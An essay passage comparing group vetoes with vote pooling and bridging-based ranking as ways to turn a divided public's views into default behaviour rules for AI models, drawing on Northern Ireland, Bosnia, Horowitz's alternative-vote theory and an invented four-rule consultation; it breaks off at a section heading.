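# Vote pooling and bridging-based ranking as alternatives to group vetoes over AI rules

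## Why majority approval is not enough for AI rules

Vote pooling and bridging-based ranking are ways of making collective decisions that reward support from people who usually disagree. Vote pooling comes from the design of elections in ethnically or religiously divided countries, where a candidate who needs some votes from outside her own group has a reason to seek them. Bridging-based ranking comes from the design of social media and online consultations, where software ranks an item higher if people on both sides of a divide respond well to it. Both are alternatives to a blunter safeguard, the group veto, which gives a recognised group or its representatives an explicit right to block a decision whatever the overall majority wants.

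These methods have recently gained a possible new use in setting rules for AI models. Companies that build AI models write down how the models should behave, and some have begun to ask the public for help. When the public is divided, someone has to decide what counts as its answer. The obvious procedure, adopting whatever most people approve, puts small groups at a disadvantage, partly because they can be outvoted and partly because of the way people use AI models.

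### What a behaviour rule is

A behaviour rule is a written instruction on how an AI model should act, and it can be a single line. One list from Anthropic (2023), which develops the Claude models, includes instructions to choose the response "least likely to judge and condemn users" and to encourage acceptance of people of different races, ages and religions.

AI developers now publish their rules in long documents, such as Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) and OpenAI's Model Spec. Anthropic uses the constitution in training and writes that its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, presents the Spec as the public description of how the company wants its models to behave. These rules are targets that developers train models toward, and neither company promises that its models always meet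 them.

Most of the rules can be overridden. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates a small set of hard rules, which no user or developer can override, from a larger set of defaults, which hold until somebody asks for something else. The hard rules are mostly prohibitions aimed at catastrophic risks, physical harm and lawbreaking. Anthropic makes a similar distinction. Claude should never help anyone create a biological weapon, but it gives balanced perspectives on controversial topics only by default, and a business running a debate-practice app can switch that off. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares OpenAI's October text with the previous one and finds that users can still explicitly override what the Spec calls user-level principles.

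Hardly anybody wants a chatbot that helps with nerve gas, so the public is much more likely to disagree about defaults on religion, politics, humour and morals than about the hard rules.

### One default for many users

Many people send a model the same question, and it usually cannot see who is asking. Anthropic therefore asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and to look for the best response to all of them, since its decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". Anthropic's example is a question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed. Most of the 1,000 are probably curious or cautious and a few may mean harm, but Claude has to choose one way of answering them all.

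Anthropic uses this exercise to consider differing intentions, but it works just as well for differing convictions. Suppose the message asks for a joke about a religion, and some of the 1,000 people sending it belong to that religion. Whether the default is to write the joke or to decline, it applies to everyone who does not ask for something different.

Letting users override defaults greatly reduces the problem for some rules. A user who wants her own tradition's moral view first can simply ask for it. A believer who dislikes jokes about his religion can also tell the model to stop making them, but that instruction applies only to his own conversations. He cannot stop the model from making those jokes with his neighbours or his children's classmates, and those may well be the conversations he minds. In a related point about opinions, Anthropic says that Claude talks with so many people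 at once that nudging them toward its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

The developer also can't leave the matter to a more intelligent model. OpenAI argues that intelligence can often substitute for detailed rules in fields with objective success criteria, such as mathematics, but that it does not determine which tradeoffs to make between values. Anthropic concedes that full neutrality may not be available, and aims in that case for value judgments that "wide swaths of relevant stakeholders" can feel reasonably comfortable with. This standard leaves open how many people must be comfortable and whether it matters who is left out. Anthropic has already asked about 1,000 Americans to help pick rules for a chatbot. Votes like theirs can be used to measure how widely a rule is supported, and the simplest threshold is a majority.

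### What a majority does to a small group

An invented consultation has 1,000 participants, with 560 in group A, 300 in group B and 140 in group C, a religious minority. Each participant approves or rejects each of four proposed behaviour rules. The numbers below are made up so that different methods can be applied to the same case.

| Proposed rule | A (560) | B (300) | C (140) | All 1,000 | Majority approval |
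|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1: the model may joke about any religion | 90% | 70% | 5% | 72.1% | passes |
| Rule 2: the model describes religions neutrally and criticises them only when asked | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65.0% | passes |
| Rule 3: the model never depicts C's sacred figures | 40% | 45% | 95% | 49.2% | fails |
| Rule 4: the model presents A's moral view first | 95% | 15% | 20% | 60.5% | passes |

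The overall figure weights each group's approval by its size. For Rule 1, 504 members of A, 210 of B and 7 of C approve, which makes 721 out of 1,000.

Majority approval passes Rules 1, 2 and 4. Rule 2 has 65% support in every group, but the results on the other three rules all go against a large majority of group C. The rule with the most support overall has almost none in C, and Rule 3, the only rule that fails, is the one C wants most.

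Rules 1, 2 and 4 pass and Rule 3 fails however the members of C vote. Rule 3 would still have failed, with 499 votes, if all 140 members had approved it instead of 133. Rule 1 would have passed with 714 votes even if all 140 had rejected it, and Rules 2 and 4 would also have passed without any votes from C.

Group B is larger but not much safer. Group A has 56% of the participants, and 532 of its members approve Rule 4, which is enough to pass it even if everyone else opposes it.

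An approval ballot also records only a yes or a no, not how much the voter cares. A member of A who finds religious jokes mildly funny counts as much as a member of C who finds them an insult to what he holds sacred. The majority can still be right about some rules, since minorities can ask for too much. Rule 3, for example, would forbid the model to depict C's sacred figures for anyone, including art historians. Most of A and most of B reject it, perhaps for good reasons. But a count of approvals would be the same whether the 279 people who reject Rule 1 were scattered at random or included nearly every member of one religion.

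### Two remedies from divided societies

Political scientists have debated this problem for decades in the context of countries where the groups are ethnic or religious and the losers may take up arms. In a 1977 book, Arend Lijphart argued that the groups should share power. His model, consociationalism, has four parts, which Bogaards lists in *Consociationalism and Centripetalism*: proportionality, a grand coalition of communal leaders, group autonomy, and mutual vetoes that protect vital interests. The model leaves the groups as they are and gives each a secure place in government. Austria, Belgium, the Netherlands and Switzerland were the classic cases, and Northern Ireland and Lebanon are among the current ones. The mutual veto carries over most directly to AI rules, since it would let C's representatives strike out Rule 1.

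Donald Horowitz argued for a different approach, known as centripetalism, in a 1985 book, and Benjamin Reilly later became another leading advocate. Centripetalists object that consociationalism copies a country's divisions into its institutions by giving each group its own seats and leaders. They would rather make politicians depend on votes from outside their own group, so that moderation helps them win. They call the resulting exchange of votes across group lines vote pooling. Horowitz's preferred way to bring it about is the alternative vote, an election with ranked ballots.

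The two schools differ less in actual constitutions than in textbooks, and Bogaards found that several countries combine them. Burundi shares power among its groups and also requires parties to put up multi-ethnic lists of candidates. In Malaysia, Malay, Chinese and Indian parties formed an alliance before independence that shared power internally and won elections by pooling votes. Its successor governed until 2018. A developer choosing how to decide AI rules could therefore draw on both schools.

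Ovadya (2022) proposed a similar idea for social media in *Bridging-Based Ranking*. The algorithms that choose what people see on Facebook, YouTube or TikTok commonly favour whatever a user is most likely to click on, watch or react to. Sensational and divisive material attracts attention, so politicians, journalists and others who want attention make more of it. Ovadya coined the term "bridging-based ranking" for an algorithm that instead rewards behaviour that bridges divides, for instance by favouring posts that lead to positive interactions across diverse audiences, even when the topic is divisive.

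Ovadya's illustration has a green party, a blue party and four posts. For a green reader, the bridging algorithm ranks first the only post that members of both parties actively liked, even though its author is not green, and ranks the most divisive post last. His early real-world examples were Birdwatch and Polis. Birdwatch, which later became Community Notes, was Twitter's experiment with notes that users attach to posts. Polis is the consultation platform that Anthropic used for its survey of Americans.

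Ovadya called the usual ranking "centrifugal" and his own "centripetal", a term Horowitz's school also uses, and noted in a footnote that democratic elections are ranking systems too. Both Horowitz and Ovadya give the groups no formal powers. Instead, they change the incentives so that a candidate or poster who can please only one side does worse. In the invented consultation, such incentives ought to favour Rule 2, which every group likes moderately, over Rule 1, which has more approvals in total.

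A candidate can moderate her position to win, but a written AI rule changes only if someone redrafts it. Rewards for cross-group support can therefore produce better behaviour rules only if they influence the people who draft the proposals. Otherwise, they can only select the best of the existing drafts.

Some critics would prefer fixed rights to any of this. Nossel, who sits on the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's content decisions, objects in *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* that Anthropic's document is "about vibes, not rights". A bill of rights might well help C, but somebody still has to decide which rights it includes, and a divided public will disagree about that too.

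### What protecting a minority can mean

Whether vetoes or rewards protect C better depends on what "protect" means, and there are at least four things it can mean.

The most familiar reason is to stop a harmful rule. C wants to remove Rules 1 and 4, and B also wants to remove Rule 4.

C also wants a protection of its own, Rule 3. A veto would let C stop a harmful rule, but C needs other people's agreement to win a protection. A method could therefore be excellent at keeping bad rules out without giving C anything it asked for.

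Some people belong to minorities that no authority has recognised as groups. The participants in the example are already labelled by group, which is convenient but unrealistic. In a real consultation, somebody has to draw up the list of groups, and it will leave some people out. Of the 279 participants who reject Rule 1, 146 belong to A or B, and some of those 146 may be devout members of faiths too small for anyone to have listed. A minority can also cut across the main political divide, as disabled people do in most countries. No bloc represents such a minority, and software that looks for the main divide may not detect it.

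Finally, protecting a minority should not require deadlock. When a parliament blocks a bill, the old law usually stays in force and everyone knows what it is. When a group blocks an AI rule, there may be no earlier rule to fall back on, yet the model must still respond in some way when a user asks for a joke about a religion. That default response is not neutral. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) points out that a reply to a question with no universal right answer inevitably reflects certain values. Anthropic measured how those values vary across models and languages in 300,000 conversations, so the default may change when the company releases a new model, without anyone having voted on it. Having the model refuse does not solve this, since a refusal is also a way of treating the person who asked, and Anthropic tells Claude never to regard an unhelpful response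 as automatically safe. C could block Rule 1 and then find that the model jokes about its religion anyway, because of how its training turned out.

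## What a group veto guarantees and what it costs

John C. Calhoun, a South Carolina senator and former US vice-president, made the best-known early argument for giving a group like C a veto. In *A Disquisition on Government*, published posthumously in 1851, he distinguished two ways of finding out what a community wants. One is a numerical majority, which counts everyone together, and the other is a concurrent majority, which counts each major interest separately and allows the government to act only if every interest consents.

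Calhoun thought that elections alone could not protect smaller interests, because the winners could tax the losers and keep the benefits for themselves. A group that can block decisions doesn't have to rely on the winners' goodwill. He also expected blocking power to make people more reasonable, since nobody could get anything done without accommodating everyone else. One of his examples was the jury, whose twelve members must all agree on a verdict and usually do.

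A group veto protects whoever holds it, even a group that is oppressing others. Calhoun most wanted to protect the interests of the slaveholding states, where enslaved people had no veto.

Lijphart's power-sharing model includes a mutual veto because a minority with seats in a grand coalition can still lose every vote inside it. He admitted that a minority might abuse the veto, but expected restraint for three reasons. Because every group has a veto, one that blocks too often can expect the others to block what it wants. Having a veto should also make a group feel secure, and so less inclined to use it. Finally, the groups' leaders can see that constant blocking would paralyse a government they belong to. In *Minority Veto Rights in Power Sharing Systems*, Kelleher (2005) is more guarded, warning that a veto may immobilise or destabilise a system unless its designers are careful and its holders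 treat it as a last resort.

### The choices in designing a veto

Group vetoes vary widely, depending on who holds them, which subjects they cover, how many people it takes to trigger them, and what happens once they are triggered. Each of these has to be decided. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, the constitution names the groups that hold a veto, while in Northern Ireland each member of the Assembly chooses to be labelled unionist, nationalist or other.

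| Veto | Who can trigger it | Subjects | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Ireland, original form | Any 30 Assembly members | Anything put to a vote | The proposal needs support from both unionists and nationalists |
| Northern Ireland, since the reform | 30 members from at least two parties, who must confirm after 14 days | Most votes, but not sanctions on members or the first vote on a bill's principles | As before |
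| Bosnia and Herzegovina | A majority of the Bosniak, Croat or Serb delegates in the upper house | A group's "vital national interest" | The proposal needs a majority of each group's delegates, unless another group disputes the claim |

Some vetoes only delay a bill. In Belgium, three quarters of the members of a language group in parliament can suspend a bill while the government reconsiders it. In South Tyrol, a largely German-speaking province of Italy, opponents can instead challenge a bill in court if it passed without the support of two thirds of a language group, according to Slugger O'Toole's *Has Northern Ireland’s community veto problem been solved?* (2026), a report on a December seminar in Belfast.

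### Northern Ireland's petition of concern

The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 largely ended three decades of violence between unionists, who want Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who want a united Ireland. The Assembly it created has a veto called the petition of concern. Once 30 members sign a petition against a proposal, a simple majority can no longer pass it. The proposal then needs either a majority of each side or 60% of all members voting, including at least 40% of each side, according to agendaNi's *Unionists veto EU observer status motion*.

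Members rarely used the petition of concern at first. McCaffrey (2013), in *Additional information on Petitions of Concern*, counted 7 petitions in the 1998 to 2003 term and 33 in the 2007 to 2011 term. The Detail's *Stormont's petition of concern used 115 times in five years* counted 115 in the 2011 to 2016 term. That figure exaggerates the number of disputes because members petition separately against each amendment, and one unionist party, the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP), opposed 47 amendments to a single welfare bill. The 115 petitions concerned 31 bills and motions, which is still a lot in five years for a veto meant as a last resort.

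The subjects of the petitions also changed over time. In McCaffrey's list, the earliest petitions concern the Union flag and the display of Easter lilies, a republican emblem, in the parliament buildings. Later ones concern a proposed incinerator, an advertising campaign about carbon dioxide and four amendments to a bill on caravans. It's hard to see how the caravan amendments affected a vital interest of unionists.

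Same-sex marriage became the most famous case. In November 2015 the Assembly voted for it by 53 to 52, but the DUP had lodged a petition with 32 signatures (International Bar Association, *Northern Ireland*), and the proposal failed because most unionists opposed it. Gay people, a minority found among both unionists and nationalists, had no veto of their own. Amnesty International found it ironic that a device for protecting minorities had denied this one a right (cited in The Conversation, *How a majority vote for marriage equality in Northern Ireland was blocked*). Same-sex marriage became legal only after the UK Parliament legislated in 2019, while Northern Ireland had no government of its own.

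Parties also used petitions to protect their own members. Douglas Bain, who investigated complaints against Assembly members, told The Detail that five members had been found guilty of misconduct since September 2012 and that petitions had spared three of them any punishment.

The DUP lodged 82 of the 115 petitions alone. It held 38 seats after the 2011 election and was the only party that could reach the 30 signatures required without allies. The main nationalist parties, Sinn Féin and the Social Democratic and Labour Party (SDLP), signed 29 petitions each. They needed signatures from other parties, which may explain part of the difference.

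In January 2020 the five main parties agreed to reform the petition, and Westminster put much of the agreement into law in 2022. A petition still needs 30 signatures, but they must now come from at least two parties. The Northern Ireland Office's *Northern Ireland (Ministers, Elections and Petitions of Concern) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2021) describes a new 14-day wait, after which 30 members must confirm the petition. The parties also promised to use the petition only in the most exceptional circumstances.

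The reform seemed to work for several years, but it was little tested. The DUP had dropped below 30 seats in 2017, and the Assembly was not functioning from then until 2020 and again for about two years until early 2024. According to agendaNi, no petition succeeded between November 2015 and January 2026, when unionists used one to defeat a motion asking for observer status in the European Parliament. The motion had no legal force. Under the 2020 agreement, such motions should have been exempt, but the Assembly had not yet written the exemption into its rules.

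In June 2026 the DUP, another unionist party and four members of a third used another petition to delay a vote on raising the age of criminal responsibility from 10 to 14, as NI4Kids' *Stormont Petition of Concern Delays Vote on Raising Age of Criminal Responsibility* reported. In November unionists used one again to block a bill that would have required the education department to plan for enough teachers and other staff in Irish-language schools. Tuairisc.ie's *Bille Gaelscolaíochta Shinn Féin caite i dtraipisí i ndiaidh vóta i Stormont* reports that 43 of the 73 members present supported the bill. The reform requires signatures from two parties, but both can be from the same side of the divide, and all three petitions came from unionist parties acting together.

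In 2008, Sinn Féin and the SDLP had themselves petitioned against motions about Irish-language schools. A petition can only block motions, so it could not help them pass what they wanted in 2026.

### Bosnia and Herzegovina's vital national interest veto

Bosnia's constitution dates from the 1995 peace agreement that ended its war. The upper house of parliament, the House of Peoples, has five Bosniak, five Croat and five Serb delegates. A majority of any group's delegates, as few as three people, may declare that a proposal would destroy their people's vital national interest. The proposal then needs a majority of the delegates present and voting in each group.

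Another group can dispute the claim. According to the Parliamentary Assembly of BiH, a commission of three delegates, one chosen by each group, then has five days to settle the matter. If it fails, the case goes to the Constitutional Court. A commission with one member from each group will often fail, as happened in May 2017, when the Croat and Serb members rejected a Bosniak claim and the commission referred the dispute to the court.

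The Constitutional Court of Bosnia and Herzegovina can reject a veto claim altogether. By 2013 it had struck down the old law on personal identification numbers, and parliament took so long to replace it that newborn children could not get numbers. Huge crowds protested in Sarajevo. The BiH Dayton Project reported that when a new law came forward, Bosniak delegates blocked it on the ground that the government had rushed it. This left the country without a law on the numbers in the meantime, since the old one was gone. That September the court rejected Bosniak claims about four bills, including one on identification numbers, because a proposal to consider a bill urgently was not the kind of decision that a group could veto.

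Under the constitution, the court only has to check whether a claim is procedurally regular, but in practice it seems to do more. At the Belfast seminar, the legal scholar Alex Schwartz said that in the Bosnian system a group must prove that a measure actually impairs its interest. This is the main difference from Northern Ireland, where 30 signatures are enough and nobody has to give a convincing reason.

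Bosnians outside the three named peoples, such as Jews and Roma, have no veto because the constitution reserves every seat in the House of Peoples for those three. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights found this exclusion discriminatory.

### Objections to vetoes, and possible repairs

The most common objection to group vetoes is that they cause deadlock, but the evidence is mixed. Schwartz pointed out in 2014 that the Northern Ireland Assembly had passed 86 laws since 2007, while the Scottish Parliament, which has no such veto, had passed only 15 more. The count omits proposals that members abandoned because they expected a veto petition, but the legislature was clearly not paralysed. Northern Ireland's worst deadlocks came from a different blocking right. The First Minister and deputy First Minister hold office jointly, so when the deputy resigned in January 2017, the First Minister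 lost office too, and the region went three years without a functioning government.

Blocking sometimes led to a bargain, as Calhoun hoped. In 2015 Sinn Féin and the SDLP stopped a welfare bill that Assembly members had backed by 58 votes to 39, according to Disability Rights UK. The parties agreed on a revised version that November. But the House of Commons had to pass the legislation, so the bargain depended partly on an outside parliament that could act when the Assembly could not.

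There is much better evidence for the charge that parties use vetoes for their own advantage. Slugger O'Toole's *Weekly Bulletin 14/11/26* (2026) reports that the DUP's leader linked the petition against the schools bill to Sinn Féin's "arrogance" in a dispute over a Protestant parade. The bill's sponsor called the petition a "disgraceful abuse", while a DUP member replied that the party had used a lawful mechanism. Another unionist leader said instead that the bill duplicated work already under way and cost too much. None of these arguments had much to do with whether staffing plans for Irish-language schools would harm unionists. *Veto Rights and Vital Interests* (McCulloch and Zdeb, 2022), which compares Northern Ireland, Bosnia and North Macedonia, likewise notes that groups sometimes use vetoes to protect themselves and sometimes simply to obstruct, even against the interests of minorities.

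Vetoes can also entrench divisions between groups, because they put those who belong to no group at a disadvantage. The Alliance Party's members designate as neither unionist nor nationalist, so they count in neither bloc when a petition requires support from both. Schwartz measured the effect by calculating how often each party's votes would decide the outcome if every combination of parties were equally likely. Compared with simple majority voting, the cross-community rules reduce Alliance's voting power on this measure by about 41 percentage points, and only the DUP gains. Real parties don't combine at random, so the exact figure means little, but the rules clearly weaken Alliance.

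Centripetalists add that a veto gives politicians no reason to moderate. A politician who depends only on unionist votes can win them by blocking, and gains little from a compromise that nationalists like. In the month of the schools petition, a poll put the DUP at 14%, its lowest in five years and level with a more hardline unionist party, with an election due in May. It is hard to expect Lijphart's restraint from a party in that position. A veto can also stop proposals that have support from both sides. In 2013 the DUP and the SDLP jointly proposed a limit on abortion, but a petition by Sinn Féin stopped it, as The Irish Times' *Stormont rejects limit on abortion service* reported.

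Most people who want to keep vetoes would answer these objections with better design, such as a narrower scope. Schwartz suggests presuming that flags, emblems, language and national identity are legitimate grounds for a petition, unless the measure would do no appreciable harm to the other community. He doubts that the objection to the schools bill would pass this test, even though the bill concerned a language. Somebody has to apply the test, and Schwartz thinks some supervision by judges is probably inevitable. Judicial supervision would filter out bad claims but also move the final decision from the group to a court.

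Another option is to make the veto harder to trigger. Schwartz argued that requiring a second party widens the range of policies that can pass, because fewer petitions qualify. The events of 2026 suggest that the requirement works poorly when the second party is an ally. The Assembly also considered replacing the petition with a weighted majority of 65%, which would have removed the need for group labels, but its review committee agreed on none of the proposals.

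Defenders can answer the objection that vetoes do not reward moderation by arguing that parties with vetoes may trade a loss on one issue for a gain on another. Schwartz accepts this, but says that selling a compromise to one's own voters is hard in a divided society and that institutions cannot remove this difficulty.

### A veto on the four proposed rules

In the invented consultation, the simplest veto requires a majority in every group. Only Rule 2 passes, with 65% support in each. C blocks Rule 1, which just 5% of its members approve, and B and C both block Rule 4. Rule 3 has 95% support in C but fails because most members of A and B reject it. Northern Ireland's alternative test, which requires 60% support overall and 40% in each group, gives the same four results. Rule 3 meets the 40% requirement in every group but fails with 49.2% overall.

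C is much better off than under majority approval because it has stopped two rules it opposed, but it still has no protection for its sacred figures. Narrowing the veto would not give it that protection. If a court decided that A and B had no vital interest in Rule 3 and took away their right to block it, the rule would still fail, because it would need an ordinary majority and has only 492 votes out of 1,000.

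The trigger matters even more to a group as small as C. Under the Bosnian model, a majority of C's own members could easily start a veto, but Northern Ireland requires a fixed number of signatures from the whole chamber. When the Assembly had 108 members, the required 30 signatures were 27.8% of them. The same share of the consultation would be 278 people, and 279 reject Rule 1, so C could stop the rule only if practically every opponent in A and B also signed. The Assembly now has 90 members, so the share is a third, which C could not reach even if every opponent signed. A trigger high enough to restrain large groups can leave small ones unable to use the veto at all. A weighted majority of 65% would not help C either, since Rule 1 has 72.1%.

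C might still use its veto to bargain for a protection. A badly wants Rule 4, which needs consent from both B and C. C could offer its consent in return for A's support on Rule 3, although B would also have to agree to both rules. Party leaders can make deals like this, but the 1,000 participants in a consultation answer separately and have nobody to negotiate for them.

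## How ranked ballots make candidates seek votes from other groups

If a group veto leads to compromise, it does so after an election, when the groups' leaders hold office and can bargain with each other. Horowitz wanted the bargaining to start before the election, while politicians still need votes, and he thought ranked ballots could bring this about.

### From the majority threshold to moderation

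Under his preferred system, the alternative vote (known in the United States as instant-runoff voting), voters rank the candidates. A candidate with more than half of the first preferences wins. Otherwise, officials eliminate the candidate with the fewest and transfer each of that candidate's ballots to the voter's next choice. They repeat this until someone has a majority.

Under plurality voting, the candidate with the most votes wins, even without a majority. Someone in a four-way race can therefore win with as little as 26%, as Horowitz points out in *Electoral Systems and Their Goals* (2003), and a candidate's own group may well supply that many votes. Under the alternative vote, a candidate needs more than 50%. If her group is too small or too divided to provide that, she must get the rest from people whose first choice was somebody else.

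Horowitz argues in *A Democratic South Africa?* (1991) that most voters will give their first preference to a candidate from their own group, but some may give a second or third preference to a moderate from another group. They will do so only if that candidate seems moderate to them, which gives her a reason to drop positions that they find threatening. Parties can also agree to swap second preferences, and Horowitz expects such agreements to require concessions from both sides on ethnic issues.

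Critics of the alternative vote complain that a party with 40% of the first preferences may win no seats if all other voters rank it last. Horowitz thinks a divided society needs exactly this result, because the party lost by not offering other parties' supporters anything in return for their second preferences.

Politicians who win this way risk losing the other group's preferences at the next election if they break their promises to it. Horowitz contrasts the resulting coalitions with "coalitions of convenience", which parties form after an election just to reach a majority of seats. He expects these later coalitions to be fragile when a divisive ethnic issue comes up.

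In this theory, candidates still get most of their votes from their own group. *Ethnic Power Sharing* (Horowitz, 2014) describes moderates as appealing for outside votes "at the margin". A rival can accuse a moderate of selling out her own group, so she also has an incentive not to moderate, and Horowitz accepts that either incentive could prove stronger.

### When the incentive is strong enough

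Horowitz says vote pooling needs several parties, districts with a mixture of groups, and electoral incentives to pool votes. Voters must also be willing to rank candidates across group lines.

Mixed districts are often hard to find because ethnic groups tend to live in different places. If a district contains only one group and most of its voters support the same party, that party wins on first preferences and second preferences don't affect the result. Lijphart (1997), in *Disproportionality under Alternative Voting*, cites a calculation by Andrew Reynolds that 94% of single-member districts in South Africa's 1994 election would have had an outright majority winner. Horowitz had suggested larger districts with several members each, partly to avoid this problem.

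Governments can also redraw mixed districts. In Malaysia, successive boundary changes undermined the multi-ethnic coalition's vote pooling by packing Chinese voters into large districts with few Malays. Malay candidates then needed fewer Chinese votes, while Chinese candidates in the coalition often still needed Malay ones. Horowitz blames this unequal exchange for a pro-Malay bias in policy. He doubts that electoral commissions can resist such pressure where the rule of law is weak.

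Party competition within a group matters because a united majority can win without votes from other groups. The Malaysian coalition formed when the leading Malay party faced a popular Malay rival and wanted Chinese votes to fend him off. But this competition also makes seeking outside votes risky, because voters who dislike compromise can switch to a rival within their own group.

Horowitz cites the Republic of Ireland, where 20% to 25% of votes transfer at least once, as evidence that voters will use lower preferences. This shows that people understand ranked ballots, but most of those voters were not supporting candidates from another ethnic group. For countries where people are reluctant to do that, he suggested making second or third preferences compulsory.

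The Republic of Ireland and Northern Ireland use a related system, the single transferable vote, which fills several seats per district from ranked ballots. To win a seat, a candidate needs only a quota of votes, which in a four-seat district is one vote more than a fifth of the total. A large group can reach that quota without votes from other groups, so Horowitz thinks the system gives parties less reason to compromise than the alternative vote does.

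Horowitz rates the single transferable vote above plurality voting for encouraging vote pooling, but in the two cases he compared, parties pooled votes in Malaysia under plurality rules and failed to do so in Northern Ireland under the single transferable vote. He attributed this to unusual party competition in Malaysia, where the coalition at first faced no serious rivals on its extremes. He concluded that other divided countries would need stronger incentives. Another possible conclusion is that the voting system matters less than the parties and voters who use it.

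Reilly's version of centripetalism puts less weight on any one kind of ballot. In *Cross-Ethnic Voting*, Reilly (2020) asks whether politicians depend on votes from groups other than their own base, and grades electoral systems as strongly, moderately or weakly centripetal. His cases include party lists with places for particular ethnic groups, seats reserved for candidates from one community but elected by all voters, and one-way vote pooling, in which one group's votes help another's candidates but not the reverse. Horowitz also considers some of these devices, but his main argument is about parties exchanging preferences.

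### Counting the four proposed rules

The alternative vote picks a single winner, so suppose the developer in the invented consultation will adopt only one of the four rules. The 1,000 participants rank them as follows.

| Group | Voters | Ranking, from first to last |
|---|---|---|
| A | 350 | Rule 4, Rule 1, Rule 2, Rule 3 |
| A | 210 | Rule 1, Rule 2, Rule 4, Rule 3 |
| B | 170 | Rule 2, Rule 1, Rule 3, Rule 4 |
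| B | 130 | Rule 1, Rule 2, Rule 3, Rule 4 |
| C | 140 | Rule 3, Rule 2, Rule 4, Rule 1 |

Plurality voting would choose Rule 4, which presents A's moral view first, because it has the most first-choice votes, 350, but the alternative vote would choose a different rule.

| Rule | First count | Second count | Final count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1: jokes about any religion | 340 | 340 | 510 |
| Rule 2: neutral description | 170 | 310 | out |
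| Rule 3: no depiction of C's sacred figures | 140 | out | out |
| Rule 4: A's moral view first | 350 | 350 | 490 |

Rule 3 is eliminated first, and its 140 ballots move to Rule 2. Rule 2 is eliminated next. Its 170 ballots from B move to Rule 1 and its 140 from C move to Rule 4, so Rule 1 wins 510 to 490.

This result is better for B, which ranks Rule 4 last. The winner also has support in two groups, whereas Rule 4 had no first preferences outside A. But C gets the rule it likes least, even though all 140 of its ballots counted against that rule in the final round. Under a majority threshold, the winner needs support from more than one faction, but once it has enough, the remaining groups can be ignored.

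If Rule 4 had sponsors, they would see from the count that they lost by 20 votes and would have won by 501 to 499 if 11 more people had preferred their rule to Rule 1. They might redraft it so that the model gives B's moral view straight after A's. Rule 1's sponsors could respond by exempting C's sacred figures from jokes, which might win them some of C's 140 ballots. Horowitz expects competition to benefit a small group in this way.

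However, Rule 4's sponsors could also find their 11 voters in group A, where 210 people prefer Rule 1 and may be easier to persuade than anyone in B. Group A could choose the winner alone if its members agreed, so B's preferences matter only because A is split.

The outcome also depends heavily on the order in which options are eliminated, so a compromise can lose even if most voters prefer it to the winner. Rule 2, the only one that most of every group approves, would beat Rule 4 by 650 to 350 in a straight contest, but it is eliminated before the final round. If 16 people who ranked Rule 1 first and Rule 2 second had swapped the two, Rule 1 would have been eliminated instead, and Rule 2 would have won by 650 to 350.

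### Fraenkel and Grofman's model

Jon Fraenkel and Bernard Grofman found the same weakness when they formalized Horowitz's theory in *A neo-Downsian model of the alternative vote* (2004). They were interested in Fiji, which adopted the alternative vote for its parliament in 1997, partly on Horowitz's advice. Their model has four parties on a line, in this order: radical Indo-Fijian, moderate Indo-Fijian, moderate indigenous Fijian and radical indigenous Fijian. Indo-Fijians are descendants of people who came from India under British rule.

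The model assumes that each voter has a favourite party and likes the others less the further they lie from it in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Only eight of the 24 possible rankings of four parties fit this pattern. All eight put one of the radical parties last, which ought to help the moderates.

In a district where 60% of the voters are Fijian and no party has a majority, the middle voter on the line prefers the moderate Fijian party. If preferences are single-peaked, that party would beat any other head-to-head. Fraenkel and Grofman asked whether the alternative vote would elect it. The table shows the percentage of first preferences for each party in three cases and in a variant of one that they published later.

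| Situation | Radical Indo-Fijian | Moderate Indo-Fijian | Moderate Fijian | Radical Fijian | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderates lead in both groups | 10 | 30 | 40 | 20 | Moderate Fijian, 60 to 40 |
| Radicals lead among Fijians | 10 | 30 | 20 | 40 | Radical Fijian, 60 to 40 |
| Radicals lead in both groups | 22 | 18 | 25 | 35 | Moderate Fijian, 65 to 35 |
| The same, with one second preference changed | 22 | 18 | 25 | 35 | Radical Fijian, 57 to 43 |

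When moderates lead in both groups, both radical parties are eliminated and their votes transfer toward the centre. Fraenkel and Grofman say they can prove that this always protects the middle party in a four-party race with single-peaked preferences.

If radicals lead among Fijians, the radical Indo-Fijian party is eliminated first and its votes go to the moderate Indo-Fijian party, which then has 40 votes. The moderate Fijian party has only 20, so it is eliminated next. Its voters rank the radical Fijian party second, and that party wins, although half the district's voters ranked a moderate party first. The winner needed votes from people who had preferred another party, as Horowitz's argument requires, but all of those votes came from its own ethnic group.

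Moderates can win even where radicals lead in both groups, but only narrowly. The moderate Indo-Fijian party is eliminated first, which leaves the moderate Fijian party with 33 votes and the radical Indo-Fijian party with 32. The radical Indo-Fijian party is eliminated next, and its votes elect the moderate Fijian candidate. If one voter in 100 ranks the radical Indo-Fijian party second instead of the moderate Fijian party, the moderate Fijian party is eliminated and the radical Fijian party wins easily.

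The alternative vote is still at least as likely as plurality to elect the middle party in races with up to four parties and single-peaked preferences. Where radicals lead in both groups, for example, plurality would have elected the radical Fijians with 35% of the vote. In the model, the alternative vote can help moderates who already have substantial support, but it doesn't reliably help those who lack it.

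Its predictions become much less certain when voters care about something besides ethnicity. A party may see its moderate co-ethnic rival as the main competitor for its voters, and prefer a deal with a party across the ethnic divide. If the two moderate parties ally and look likely to govern, the radicals at both ends have a reason to direct preferences to each other to get the government out, skipping the centre. The invented consultation has a similar problem. On a line with single-peaked preferences, only the two options at the ends could be anyone's last choice, but A ranks Rule 3 last, B ranks Rule 4 last and C ranks Rule 1 last.

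One limit of the model is that its four parties never change their positions. Horowitz's claim is partly about which candidates win, but also about how candidates change their positions to win, which the model leaves out. A radical party that moderated to attract votes from other groups would be a success for his theory, even if it kept its name.

### Horowitz's replies

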